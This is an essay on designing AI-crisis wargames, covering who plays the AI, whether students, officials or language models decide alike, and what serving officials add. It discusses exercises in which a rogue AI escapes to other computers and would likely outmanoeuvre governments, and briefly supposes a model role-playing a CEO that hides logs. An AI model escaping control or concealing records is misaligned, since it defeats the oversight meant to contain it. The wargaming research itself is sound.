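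*AGI Animals Wargame* reports an exercise in which nineteen leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw in September 2025 to test whether their strategies would survive the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Mass mobilisation struggled because governments facing the threat of war cared more about unrest and cracked down. Campaigners know better than most players what a campaign can do, but they may know less about when a government would crack down, and this result depends on both.

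### Who plays the AI

Before recruiting anyone, organisers have to decide whether the AI is an actor or a tool. In RAND's European exercises, criminals used FlowGPT as a tool, so the criminals' choices mattered. In the invented cyberattack, the agents act on their own, and their next move could depend on what the governments do. *The Endgame* had a three-player team for "The AI", but some people at the test couldn't tell whether the team was a superintelligence or a group of humans abusing powerful models. The difference affects the other players' options, because police can arrest humans but not a superintelligence.

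If the AI does act, a human can play it. Adler played the AI in a game where it became more capable every half hour, though his own abilities stayed the same. "My plans are probably all worse than what an actual superintelligence could dream up," he writes. If the other players defeat a human-played AI, that is therefore little evidence that people could defeat a real superintelligence, but a loss is more worrying because human-level planning was enough to beat them.

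That inference holds only if whoever judges the AI's plans is strict. A facilitator who knows that the player is no superintelligence may let mediocre plans succeed, on the grounds that a real AI would have found better ones. This may well be more realistic, but then the AI wins because of the facilitator's opinion about superintelligence, and the player contributes little beyond atmosphere. Organisers should at least record any such allowance.

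Some players have avoided having to plan at a superhuman level by judging the AI's prospects afterwards. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in which well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials shut down a rogue AI internationally, but only after it had escaped to a few other computers. At the end, they largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, and counted the game as lost. But this defeat was the players' own forecast, and some of them may have held the same view before the game.

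The facilitator can also speak for the AI, or a script or language model can determine what it does. Intelligence Rising has no AI player, and a roll determines whether an advanced system is safe. This is enough for a game about companies deciding whether to take a risk, because the companies need to face a consequence but don't need to talk to the AI. In the rogue-AI game that Smith and colleagues studied, the AI follows a script. This keeps the groups comparable, but the AI can't exploit a mistake that the organisers didn't foresee.

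Language models have already played states. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an off-the-shelf system played Russia against human players from NATO countries. The AI 2027 team suggests that models could play the other characters in its online game, which would then need no facilitator. A model could also play the AI, and it can answer six teams at once without tiring. However, it has no special knowledge of how a different and more capable system would behave. It may imitate the rogue AIs of fiction, or its training may make it reluctant to play a harmful part convincingly. If the AI is surprisingly cooperative, the organisers will have trouble telling whether this comes from the scenario or from the model's training.

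| Who supplies the AI's conduct | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human player | The AI should respond to people and surprise them | Can't plan like a superintelligence |
| Facilitator | The AI acts rarely, or the game is short of people | The same person chooses the AI's moves and decides whether they work |
| Script | The organisers want to compare several groups | Can't react to anything unforeseen |
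| Language model | Many teams need answers at once, or the game has to run without a facilitator | Its conduct may reflect its own training more than the role |

The facilitator's weakness is fairly easy to reduce by making the AIs a separate role. In the Montréal session, a player takes that role, and the facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the outcome of a contested action is uncertain. Whoever wants the AIs' plan to work therefore doesn't also decide whether it does.

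### One AI or several

Having one person play every copy of the AI assumes that the copies share the same goals. That is reasonable for a single system whose copies can communicate. It is a strong assumption if the crisis involves models from rival companies, or copies that have lost contact, because a game with one AI player can't show whether they would cooperate. Two AI players would be enough to find out whether the players think they would. Organisers don't need a player for every model, since they can script the systems that have little computing power.

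Several people can also play one AI together. They can work on different plans at the same time, which makes them a little more like a system that runs thousands of copies. A commenter on the critique of *The Endgame* proposed letting an online audience play the AI, because a crowd can do more thinking in a round than the players in the room. The crowd would be smarter in some ways, but its members would also leak secrets and argue with each other, and some would join mainly to see the game end in catastrophe.

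Whoever plays an AI needs to know what current systems can reach, how they copy themselves, how companies monitor them and what would stop them. Adler is an AI researcher, and the other people in that game drew on experience in AI or national security. Knowledge of governments matters too. A player with only technical knowledge will tend to treat every obstacle as a computer problem, and one who doesn't know how slowly two countries share evidence won't think of using the delay.

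A security researcher who has tested AI agents would be a good choice to play the AI in the invented cyberattack. The organisers could put this player in a fourth room with a private list of what the agents can do each day and what they can't, such as running without suitable chips. A second specialist could sit with the facilitator and judge whether each move is feasible. If the organisers can find only one such person, it may be better to make that person the judge and have a clever amateur play the AI, because a judge can stop the facilitator from accepting an impossible plan and a player can't.

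## Do officials, experts, students and language models decide differently?

If a security researcher and a clever amateur would make the same decisions when playing the AI, organisers could recruit whichever was free, and the same applies to other roles. Students are easier to book than ambassadors, and a language model can play all night, so organisers have reason to find out what a game loses when these players replace the people who would decide in a real crisis.

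Researchers have studied this question mostly on subjects other than AI. Political scientists have given officials and students the same bargaining game, and have run the same survey experiments on politicians and the public. Most experiments with language models as players simulate military crises. Organisers of AI crisis games can use this work, but they first need to know what each experiment measured.

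### Average choice, response and prediction

The claim that students decide differently from officials could mean any of three things, each of which can be true without the others. The groups may differ in their average choice, they may respond differently to the same change in conditions, or one group's choices may better predict what real decision-makers do.

Suppose organisers run the invented cyberattack scenario many times with players from three pools. Half the groups in each pool have a back channel to Beijing. The organisers count how many groups send the Chinese government the full technical evidence, and get these made-up results.

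| Player pool | Share evidence without a back channel | Share evidence with one | Effect of the back channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Students | 70% | 85% | +15 points |
| Policy analysts | 42% | 44% | +2 points |

Students share evidence far more often than officials do, so they are a poor guide to how often a cabinet would share it, though they correctly show whether a back channel helps. Analysts behave much like officials when there is no back channel, but they hardly react when one is added, so they can't reliably show its effect.

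The share of groups that send the evidence can be written as a + bC, where a is the starting level, b is the effect of a back channel, and C is 1 if there is a back channel and 0 if there isn't. Students and officials have different values of a but the same b. When the organisers subtract the share for student groups without the channel from the share for those with it, a cancels out, along with the effect of students being more trusting in general.

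This works only if the trait that sets students apart doesn't also change the back channel's effect. Officials might value a back channel because they have seen a formal message leak, which few students have. Students might also share the evidence so often without a back channel that adding one could make little difference. If 95 percent already share it, a back channel can add at most five percentage points. A student sample is therefore safer for studying something like time pressure, which everyone has experienced, than for studying a condition that means little to people who have never worked in a government.

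The table gives no evidence of how well any group predicts a real government's decisions, because its officials were also playing a game. A real cabinet under the same pressure might share the evidence 10 percent of the time, or 80 percent. If it were 80 percent, the students would have been closer than the officials.

### Where average choices differ

One of the clearer differences is in bargaining. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) had experienced policymakers play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a fixed prize and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing, so a purely self-interested player would accept any offer above zero.

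UC San Diego's announcement, *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All*, lists former members of the US House of Representatives, senior government officials, corporate strategists and think-tank experts among the players. These policymakers were significantly less likely to accept low offers than college students or a varied group of people from the internet, and they tended to offer more when proposing. Those with the most years of experience were the most likely to refuse a low offer.

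A game about the invented cyberattack could easily go wrong in this way. Suppose Beijing proposes a joint shutdown in which American companies bear nearly all the cost. Students playing the US cabinet might accept where experienced negotiators would walk out, because the students reason that a bad deal is better than a spreading AI. But the experiment doesn't show how strong this tendency would be when a country's safety is at stake. A former cabinet member can more easily afford to give up a small prize than a student can, which may explain part of the gap. Experience also may not cause the concern for fairness, since people who care about fairness may stay longer in such jobs.

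Students may also be poor stand-ins for soldiers. In *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) ran the same experiment with military officers and public university students. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the two groups made very different decisions about the same foreign situation. If half the student groups in an AI crisis game order a strike on a data centre, it would be unwise to conclude that half of all governments would.

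Officials do not always decide differently from the public, though. Curtis Bram of the University of Texas at Dallas ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found them similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance. The willingness was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in very competitive districts, and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. In games about the concentration of power, experienced politicians may therefore be no more protective of democratic rules than ordinary players. How threatening the briefing makes the other party look may matter more than whether a player has held office.

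Larger surveys of opinion also show a lot of agreement. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared how 5,741 American foreign-policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public answered 1,504 matched questions between 1975 and 2018. As Guntermann and Lenz report, the correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Part of the apparent gap between leaders and the public therefore comes from differences such as age and education rather than from holding power. If that carries over to AI, a middle-aged engineer may be a better substitute for an official than a first-year student, though neither has worked in government.

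Two groups' answers can be highly correlated even when their average choices differ greatly. If leaders were 20 points more favourable than the public on every question, the correlation would still be 1. A high correlation shows that the groups rank policies similarly, so a player pool with a correlation of 0.9 might correctly identify a shutdown as less popular than an inspection and still be far off on how many people support either. People's opinions may also differ from their decisions. Anton Peez of Goethe University Frankfurt treats the two as separate outcomes in a paired experiment on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The participants included 253 US executive staffers.

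Decision-makers also differ among themselves. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues combined behavioural experiments with a survey about international trade. They found that patience and strategic reasoning shaped the kinds of treaty people preferred. Patient people were more likely to favour agreements with many countries. Two ministers with identical careers could therefore take an AI treaty negotiation in different directions, and the result of a game with only one of them might reflect that minister's patience more than how ministers generally decide.

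### What counts as experience?

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) examines the role of experience in a wargame. Its participants played SIGNAL, an online game in which three fictional countries, two of them with nuclear weapons, compete for territory and resources. The dataset covers 425 games, with players from a laboratory pool at Berkeley and the online labour platform Mechanical Turk, as well as other volunteers. There was no separate group of senior officials, but players reported whether they had worked in national security and whether they knew about nuclear issues.

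Games with more national security workers did not have significantly more nuclear use overall, but each additional one was associated with about 40 percent higher odds that someone used a high-yield nuclear weapon. Players who said they knew about nuclear issues had about 26 percent lower odds of being the first to use a nuclear weapon, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

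This result is too weak to support a theory that officials are hawkish. Reddie and Goldblum tested several characteristics against several outcomes, so a few results will look significant by chance. Their count of experienced players in each game also includes the player whose country had no nuclear weapons. Still, the contrast is a reminder that working in a field and knowing its subject are different qualifications. None of the experiments here compares former defence officials who haven't used current models with model evaluators who have no experience of cabinet meetings.

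### Do people respond differently to the same change?

Kertzer's better-known result is about how people respond to a treatment, which is the thing that researchers change for some participants and not for others, like the back channel in the example above. Kertzer collected 26 studies in which researchers had run the same randomised experiment on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and on ordinary people. Of 162 comparisons between the two groups' responses, 39 showed a statistically significant difference. About eight of the 162 would do so by chance even if there were no real differences, and after a correction for this only 19 remained, or 12 percent.

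This is weaker support for using students to study the effects of a back channel than it seems, because two groups also respond alike when a treatment affects neither of them. When Guntermann and Lenz re-examined the data, they found that very few of the treatments had a statistically significant effect, only 28 on the public and 30 on the elites. Some participants may not have been paying attention, and some treatments may have been too weak to move anyone.

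The picture changes where the treatment did have an effect.

| Comparisons that Guntermann and Lenz included | Elites and public responded differently |
|---|---|
| All 162 in the original analysis | 12% |
| The 90 left after dropping unsuitable cases and merging similar ones | 23% |
| Treatment had a significant effect on the public | 43% |
| Treatment had a significant effect on elites | 63% |
| Treatment had a significant effect on neither group | 7% |

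The 63 percent probably overstates how often the two groups really differ. Elite samples are small, so chance can easily exaggerate how strongly elites reacted. Selecting the cases with a significant effect on elites favours those exaggerated results and makes the gap with the public look larger. The original 12 percent is probably too low, because a typical experiment with 25 officials in each condition could miss even a 20-point difference between their response and the public's. Guntermann and Lenz warn that they have too few cases for strong conclusions.

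One of the larger reported differences comes from Steven Rosenzweig's research on electoral violence. Members of the public expected voters to reject candidates who supported political violence, while politicians thought that, if anything, it might help a candidate. If politicians misjudge public anger like this, a student sample could get the effect of a threat or a crackdown wrong in a game about AI and political power, because students would react to what they know of voters like themselves, while politicians would react to a mistaken picture of voters.

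So students are a reasonable first choice for testing a change in conditions, but organisers shouldn't assume officials would respond the same way. It helps to check that players noticed the change. In the invented cyberattack, the facilitator could ask after the game who remembered having a back channel and what they thought it was for. If most of the students had forgotten about it, their lack of reaction wouldn't be evidence of how officials would use one. A few groups of officials could then play both versions to check the student result, even if there were too few to measure the effect precisely.

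### Language models against 214 experts

Language models raise the same three issues as students and add another difficulty, because organisers can change a model's conduct by changing its instructions. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most detailed comparisons of language models with human experts. Its 214 human participants had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and worked in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which a US carrier group faced many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan.

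The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. In the first move, each team recommended a response and decided how far to rely on a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. By the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The researchers also randomly varied whether China then tried to escalate or preferred to keep things as they were, and the team recommended what to do next.

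Lamparth and colleagues gave the same material to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each game, one model wrote the discussion among a team of six imaginary players and then chose the team's actions. They simulated 80 games for each set-up. All three models are now several generations old, so the figures don't describe current models, but they show how much the answer depends on what "deciding like an expert" means.

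| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts, out of 21 | Conditions that changed their choices | Probability of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | (the standard) | China's posture | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | China's posture and crew training | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | China's posture | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | China's posture | 86% |

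Which model most resembled the experts depends on the measure. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, came closest to them in average choice. But its choices changed with the crew's training, which made no significant difference to the experts, while GPT-4's and GPT-4o's choices changed with the same condition as the experts' did. GPT-4 was also the most similar to the experts in how much a peaceful first move reduced the chance of an aggressive second one.

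The agreement on conditions is less impressive than it looks, for the reason Guntermann and Lenz give about people. Two of the three conditions had no significant effect on the experts, so GPT-4 and GPT-4o mostly matched them by also showing no effect. Even the accuracy of an AI weapon didn't change the experts' recommendations. If players in an AI crisis game are equally unmoved by the technical details in their briefing, the organisers may be spending too much time on those details.

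Several differences were systematic. In the first move, all three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon, but only to pick targets automatically. In the second move, all three favoured a surge in defence production, but otherwise they differed from one another. GPT-3.5 tended to call up reserves or start a draft, GPT-4 to gather intelligence at home, and GPT-4o to use special forces or clandestine operations. A game played only by language models may therefore mainly reflect the tendencies of whichever model the organisers chose.

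The models reacted oddly to the president's instructions. The briefing told players to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Lamparth and colleagues compared simulations with and without these priorities. With them, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to choose some of the options for holding fire but didn't fire more. An organiser who adds a line about avoiding escalation would hardly expect it to be followed by more firing, though a cabinet member might also conclude that protecting sailors requires shooting first.

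The models tended to choose more aggressive actions when the imaginary discussion was longer. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. All three models also chose more actions in total, which moved them further from the experts. No setting is neutral, because leaving the discussion out is also a choice.

The models wrote poor discussions, in which the imaginary players made short statements and rarely disagreed. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players had to argue their way to an agreement didn't help. This would be a serious weakness in a one-room game about an AI crisis, where the organisers often want to see the quarrel between the Treasury and the Pentagon more than the final recommendation. Newer models can probably write a much more convincing quarrel, but that wouldn't prove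 that they decide as experts do.

### A human committee and an AI committee

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a single exercise that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in December 2023, using a scenario it adapted from the same Stanford wargaming group. A human committee and GPT-4 each played the deputies of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, an American destroyer had broken down in the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese forces were blocking attempts to help it. Members of the institute's staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

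The humans tried to coerce China by threatening force, launching offensive cyber operations, imposing broad sanctions and escorting merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly recommended talks and defensive measures, although it became more willing to signal escalation late in the game. The Chinese team backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

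This result fits the view that firmness deters China, but it is weak evidence for it. The exercise was run only once, and the China team could hear some of the human committee's discussions. Jaffer and Jones also point out that the American staff may have assumed Beijing would think as they do when they decided how it would respond to a cautious opponent. The exercise shows that two American committees behaved differently and that a third group of Americans responded to them differently.

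GPT-4 was clearly more cautious than the humans at George Mason, but in the larger study it was readier than the experts to use the AI weapon for targeting, so it is hard to label it simply a hawk or a dove. The human committee may have been unusually aggressive. The formats also differed. GPT-4 could recommend anything at George Mason, but in the larger study it had to choose from a list and faced no live opponent.

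GPT-4's long lists of suggestions may be the more useful result. They included evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee considered. In the debrief, the humans said they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if a member of staff or an AI assistant had raised them. But GPT-4 also ignored some direct questions. For an AI crisis game, these results suggest giving players a model as an assistant they can overrule before giving it its own seat. The organisers would then be studying people with an assistant, who may choose differently from people without one.

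### Where does the escalation come from?

More recent work makes the behavior of language models look even more dependent on the game. League and Dawson expected their AI players to escalate, partly because Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of simulations. In their border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, the players chose their own aims and avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players started using nuclear weapons only when Red was given the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

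Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have proposed that language models may escalate because they learn from texts full of coercive strategy and deterrence theory, with far fewer examples of leaders calming things down. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives may be responsible instead, though they admit that a few runs of each version can't settle the matter. Their game also let players write their own moves, while Payne's had them choose from a menu, so the missing menu may have mattered as well as the missing objective.

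The two explanations are compatible. A model could have learned that states use nuclear weapons to win disputes, and act on this only when told to win. To help separate the effects of the objective and the menu, a study could give some AI players both, some only one, and some neither. Giving human players the same instructions would also help. If people told to settle the dispute on their own terms also turned to nuclear weapons, the problem would lie largely in the game rather than in the choice of player.

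This matters for simulated AI crises because role sheets list many objectives. Suppose a model playing the chief executive in the invented cyberattack is given the objective "keep your company in the lead". If it hides the logs, the organisers may learn only that it followed the sheet. The same decision would be more informative if the sheet listed the chief executive's powers, debts and legal duties but left the aim open.

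### What a persona prompt can change

Organisers might create a whole cast from one language model by using persona prompts, which describe the person the model should imitate, such as a retired general or a cautious lawyer. Lamparth and colleagues gave their simulated players the same kinds of background as their human experts, including age, gender and profession. Changing the mix of backgrounds made no significant difference to any action. Even describing everyone on a team as either a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference.

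Personas had a large effect in Hogan and Brennen's *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024). In their system, Snow Globe, separate AI agents play the roles and another acts as facilitator. In one test, the leaders of two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, both wanted the same province. Each leader was either a dove or a hawk, and they ran each combination 20 times.

| Azuristan's leader | Crimsonia's leader | Runs with armed conflict |
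|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

The difference between one war and four could easily be luck, but the jump to 14 is probably too large to be. The test didn't include a hawkish Azuristan with a dovish Crimsonia, so it's unclear whether war usually requires two hawks or only a hawkish Azuristan.

Personas may have worked here and not in the earlier study for several reasons. Snow Globe gives each leader its own agent, whereas Lamparth and colleagues had one model write for everyone on a team. Snow Globe's players can also propose anything, and the AI facilitator decides whether a war breaks out. But the wording of the personas may matter most. The doves' goal was to avoid war "at all costs", and the hawks had national goals to pursue even if that meant war. These are objectives more than personalities, and the result fits League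 and Dawson's experience that an explicit objective can change everything.

If so, organisers must choose between personas that describe only a career and a temperament, which may not affect the decisions, and personas that state a goal, which may largely dictate them. The 14 wars show that a model told to accept war will often do so. That is useful for checking that the software works, but it doesn't show that real hawks start wars at that rate. Hogan and Brennen themselves caution against putting much trust in the raw probabilities.

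Personas can still help raise different concerns. In another Snow Globe exercise, a "data scientist" was more likely to raise problems with training data, and a "lawyer" was more likely to mention legal compliance. That may be enough for an organiser who wants a list of questions for a lab's crisis team. But a model talking like a lawyer is weak evidence of whether a lawyer would stop a release.

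Before a game, organisers can easily check whether personas change a language model's decisions. They can run the same decision 20 times with a cautious persona and 20 times with a reckless one, keeping the goals the same. If the choices don't change, the personas have little effect on the decision, and the organisers shouldn't report that "the cautious minister" and "the reckless minister" agreed. The same problem limits the use of language models to play foreign leaders, since a model may copy a leader's phrases but not their judgement.

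### Who comes closest to the real decision?

External validity is the extent to which we can infer conduct outside a game from conduct in it. It is the hardest of the three issues to study because it requires a real decision to compare with the game. Reddie and Goldblum say they would ideally have checked their method against the historical record, but there is very little record of nuclear crises, and even less of AI crises.

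One study compared its own wargame with a survey experiment. In the survey, people were more likely to recommend escalation when they had low-yield and other specialised nuclear weapons. In the wargame, adding these weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by only about 2 percent, which was not statistically significant. People therefore seem to respond differently to the same weapons when they answer a question than when they play against someone. This is a problem for applying survey results to simulated crises, because most of the comparisons in Kertzer's collection are closer to answering a question than to playing through a crisis.

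Players may also exploit the fact that a game ends. Everyone in SIGNAL knew which round was the last, and a player who used a nuclear weapon in that round couldn't suffer retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the final round, the estimated effect of the specialised weapons rose from 2 to 24 percent, although it was still not significant. Serving ministers would have the same incentive in an AI crisis game if they knew when it would end. Games also push people to act, as League and Dawson note, while in a real crisis people can often wait.

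For this reason, casting real officials can remove only part of the gap between a game and reality. If the actual national security adviser plays that role, the organisers no longer have to worry that a student would choose differently, but the adviser might still choose differently in a real crisis, with lives at stake, a president on the telephone and weeks of poor sleep. An experiment in which students match officials doesn't help with this, because both groups may differ in the same way from how officials would act in a real crisis.

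The conflict-forecasting research that Avin and colleagues cite compared forecasts with real outcomes, and its result favours having players interact. An organiser with a fixed budget might therefore do better with students playing the three sides than with one former official imagining what each side would do. The research doesn't show whether officials would do better than students at playing those sides.

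Among the experiments above, only Snow Globe included an AI incident as the problem to solve, and no human group played that exercise for comparison.

| Study | What the players had to decide | Part played by AI in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| LeVeck and colleagues | How to divide a prize | None |
| Mintz and colleagues | How to respond to a foreign situation | None |
| Reddie and Goldblum | How to compete for territory and resources, with nuclear weapons available | None |
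| Lamparth and colleagues | How to handle a naval confrontation | An AI-enabled weapon misfires |
| Jaffer and Jones | How to handle a naval confrontation | None |
| League and Dawson | How to handle a border dispute | None |
| Hogan and Brennen, incident exercise | How an organisation should respond to an AI failure | An AI system causes the problem |

The incident exercise uses a tabletop game called HAIWIRE, in which players draw a random AI incident and then a series of complications. A single AI player replaced the whole group and finished in under a minute, while a small human group may need twenty minutes or more. Hogan and Brennen judged its answers well-rounded, covering people and institutions as well as technical matters. But a tired crisis team at a real company may not give such well-rounded answers.

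Results from other experiments are most useful when the decision in the AI crisis resembles the one in the experiment. The ultimatum game is somewhat relevant to a negotiation over who pays for a shutdown, and the naval games to a decision about military readiness. Both are much less relevant to whether a cabinet believes a lab that says its model is under control. That judgement depends on how much the players know about AI and how far they trust companies, both of which probably differ between officials, AI researchers and students.

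RAND pooled the results of its four rogue-AI runs, so they can't show how much that matters. A proper comparison would need several groups of each kind of participant, all using the same script. The organisers could tell half the groups that an independent laboratory had confirmed the company's account. They could then compare how often officials and analysts believed the account, and how much the confirmation increased belief in each.

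The organisers could also test how well each pool predicts real decisions. Governments and companies already have to decide, in smaller AI incidents, whether to publish evidence, restrict a model or call a foreign counterpart. If the pools played games about such incidents beforehand, the organisers could record their decisions and anyone could later compare them with the real ones. A pool that predicted small incidents well might still fail in a catastrophe, but there would be more reason to choose it than an untested pool.

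## What do serving officials add to a game, and what do they cost it?

Organisers can invite officials to play instead of looking for good stand-ins. RAND did this in part for its rogue-AI scenario. The four runs had 50 players: 7 current or former principals, 10 current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

| Run | Principals | Government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
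|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Analysts filled all but one of the seats in the third run, and people from government filled every seat in the fourth. Comparing these last two runs would be interesting, but it isn't possible because Smith and colleagues pooled their results.

Findings that came up in all four runs are still informative. Even the third group must have doubted that a wide shutdown was feasible, wanted China's cooperation and feared further attacks, so a group doesn't have to be full of officials to raise these points. Findings from only one or two runs are harder to interpret. For example, one group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the communication networks that officials would need for a response, which either a former principal or a junior analyst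 might well have thought of.

### How RAND recruits and briefs its players

RAND first sought players whose current or most recent office dealt heavily with AI policy. It then looked to agencies with national security duties that advanced AI might affect, and followed up recommendations from invitees and its own AI experts. Most of the serving officials who came were civil servants, but some were political appointees or military officers. The former officials included deputy secretaries.

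These players probably knew and cared more about AI than a real cabinet would. A treasury secretary who has never thought about AI might decline an invitation to a game about it, but would have to attend a real crisis meeting.

The two-hour format with no preparation makes it easier to recruit busy people. A subject expert briefs the players each turn and answers their questions, and the players discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared. This is fairly realistic, since principals often choose among options that other people have written. But the game can't show whether a real department could have produced those options in time.

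RAND's light role-play also lets officials depart from the interests of their office. A former Treasury official can say that the department would oppose a shutdown and then argue that it would be wrong to do so. Both remarks are useful to the organisers if the notetaker records them separately. If the notetaker writes only "Treasury opposed the shutdown", nobody can tell later whether the player was describing the department or giving a personal opinion. RAND also runs some groups without assigned offices, in which people draw on their own experience.

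### What do officials notice?

In RAND's European exercises about the misuse of FlowGPT, senior officials, not analysts, played the cabinet members. Shamir and colleagues report that these officials spent time debating whether the cyberattacks were a national crisis or a more routine problem instead of responding to them. They wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. In many governments, whether an event counts as a national crisis affects who takes charge and which emergency powers they can use.

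The officials also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their countries' infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning. One drawback of moving against FlowGPT's developer was that they would have to admit a failure of their own. They saw public funding and procurement as possible ways to make developers share more information.

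It is tempting to conclude that analysts would have missed all this, but no group of analysts played the same scenario for comparison.

| What players raised | Who raised it | Evidence or inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits, such as rules of engagement for a rogue AI and civil rights concerns about shutdown switches | Some of RAND's American players | Evidence that these groups raised it; that the officials did so is a guess |
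| Who must be called: companies, foreign governments, Beijing | All four American groups | Evidence that a group made up almost entirely of analysts raises it too |
| The cost of acting against a state-backed developer | European officials | Evidence that it worries officials; that others would miss it is inference |
| When an incident becomes a national crisis | European officials | The same |

RAND could check the last two fairly easily by giving the FlowGPT scenario to think-tank analysts in Berlin or Paris. If the analysts also brought up the embarrassment of acting against a national champion, organisers wouldn't need to take up ministers' time to discover it.

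Officials may add detail more than new topics. An analyst can say that the government should call the cloud companies, while an official may know which ministry has the contact and whose lawyer must approve the request. Both contributions would appear as "coordinate with companies" in a published list of themes. Notetakers would have to record the steps players propose, as well as the subjects they raise, to find out what officials contribute.

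### Playing one's own job or someone else's

In two of RAND's four American groups, current or former principals played roles in which they had direct experience. Other games gave officials unfamiliar roles. In the CSIS exercise of 21 July 2026, House members played US officials and policy advisers against Red Kraken, an AI agent playing Beijing. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* names Michael McCaul, Shri Thanedar and three other members among the players.

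The crisis began with a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, from ports and freight rail to the AI software that runs logistics. A side won a target by having three more tokens there than the other side. The lawmakers spread their defences widely. Red Kraken first attacked West Coast ports, causing three to five days of disruption, and later attacked logistics software that the Americans had left undefended.

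This is weak evidence about the lawmakers' judgement, because Red Kraken chose its attacks in response to their defences. Suppose each side had 20 tokens. If the defenders put two on each of the ten targets, the attacker needs five to win one and can win four. If they put five on each of four targets, the attacker can win the other six with three tokens each. Experienced cyber officials would have had the same problem, though they might have made better choices about which targets to lose.

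The lawmakers weren't playing their own jobs. Congress writes laws and funds and questions agencies, but it doesn't decide where to send forces in a crisis. *House China Committee Goes to War (Game)* (Ward, Berg and colleagues, 2023) reported that House members had also played National Security Council advisers in a 2023 game about Taiwan. Playing the executive can teach legislators what an agency might need from them in a crisis, but it gives the organisers little evidence of what Congress would do.

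After the exercise, CSIS made recommendations to Congress, including a lasting renewal of the law on sharing cybersecurity information. These are its researchers' conclusions, and the researchers don't report that the players reached them. They also propose testing draft bills against an AI adversary, which would bring legislators much closer to playing themselves.

Officials who play their own jobs know how things are done, but they also have a record to protect. The official who wrote the national cyber plan can explain it better than anyone, but may be the least willing to call it useless. That official would find it easier to criticise the plan while playing a company head who receives the government's orders, but would then have to guess what a company would do. If time allows, organisers could have people play their own jobs first and then swap roles.

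### What their presence costs

Senior officials have little time, so RAND scheduled its runs for dates when it could count on at least ten players. The Pentagon had a similar difficulty with SIGMA, its 1962–1967 series of games about Southeast Asia. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, accepted an invitation to the April 1964 game and proposed a staff member, Michael Forrestal, for the team playing China (Bundy, 1964, *Letter from McGeorge Bundy to Maxwell D. Taylor*).

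The organisers of a July 1965 game tried a compromise. Officers up to the rank of major general and civilians of similar standing played for a week, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*. Senior officials then watched a video summary and discussed it. This saved the senior officials several days, but it was more like a briefing than a game for them because they didn't have to make any decisions.

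Rank can also silence people who know more. The clearest example comes from outside a game. Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* describes a gloomy forecast about South Vietnam that intelligence analysts drafted in the winter of 1962–63. The CIA director sent it back and told them to consult people who really knew the country. Those consulted were the officials responsible for the policy, and they were optimistic. The board in charge of the forecast then softened it over the objections of its own staff. Riots broke out in Hue less than four weeks after the revised forecast appeared, and the director later expressed regret.

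Something similar could happen in a game like RAND's second run, where three principals sat with four junior analysts. To reduce the risk, the facilitator could ask everyone to write down a recommendation before the discussion and then let the most junior player speak first. The facilitator could also compare these notes with the final advice to see how far people moved towards the senior players' views.

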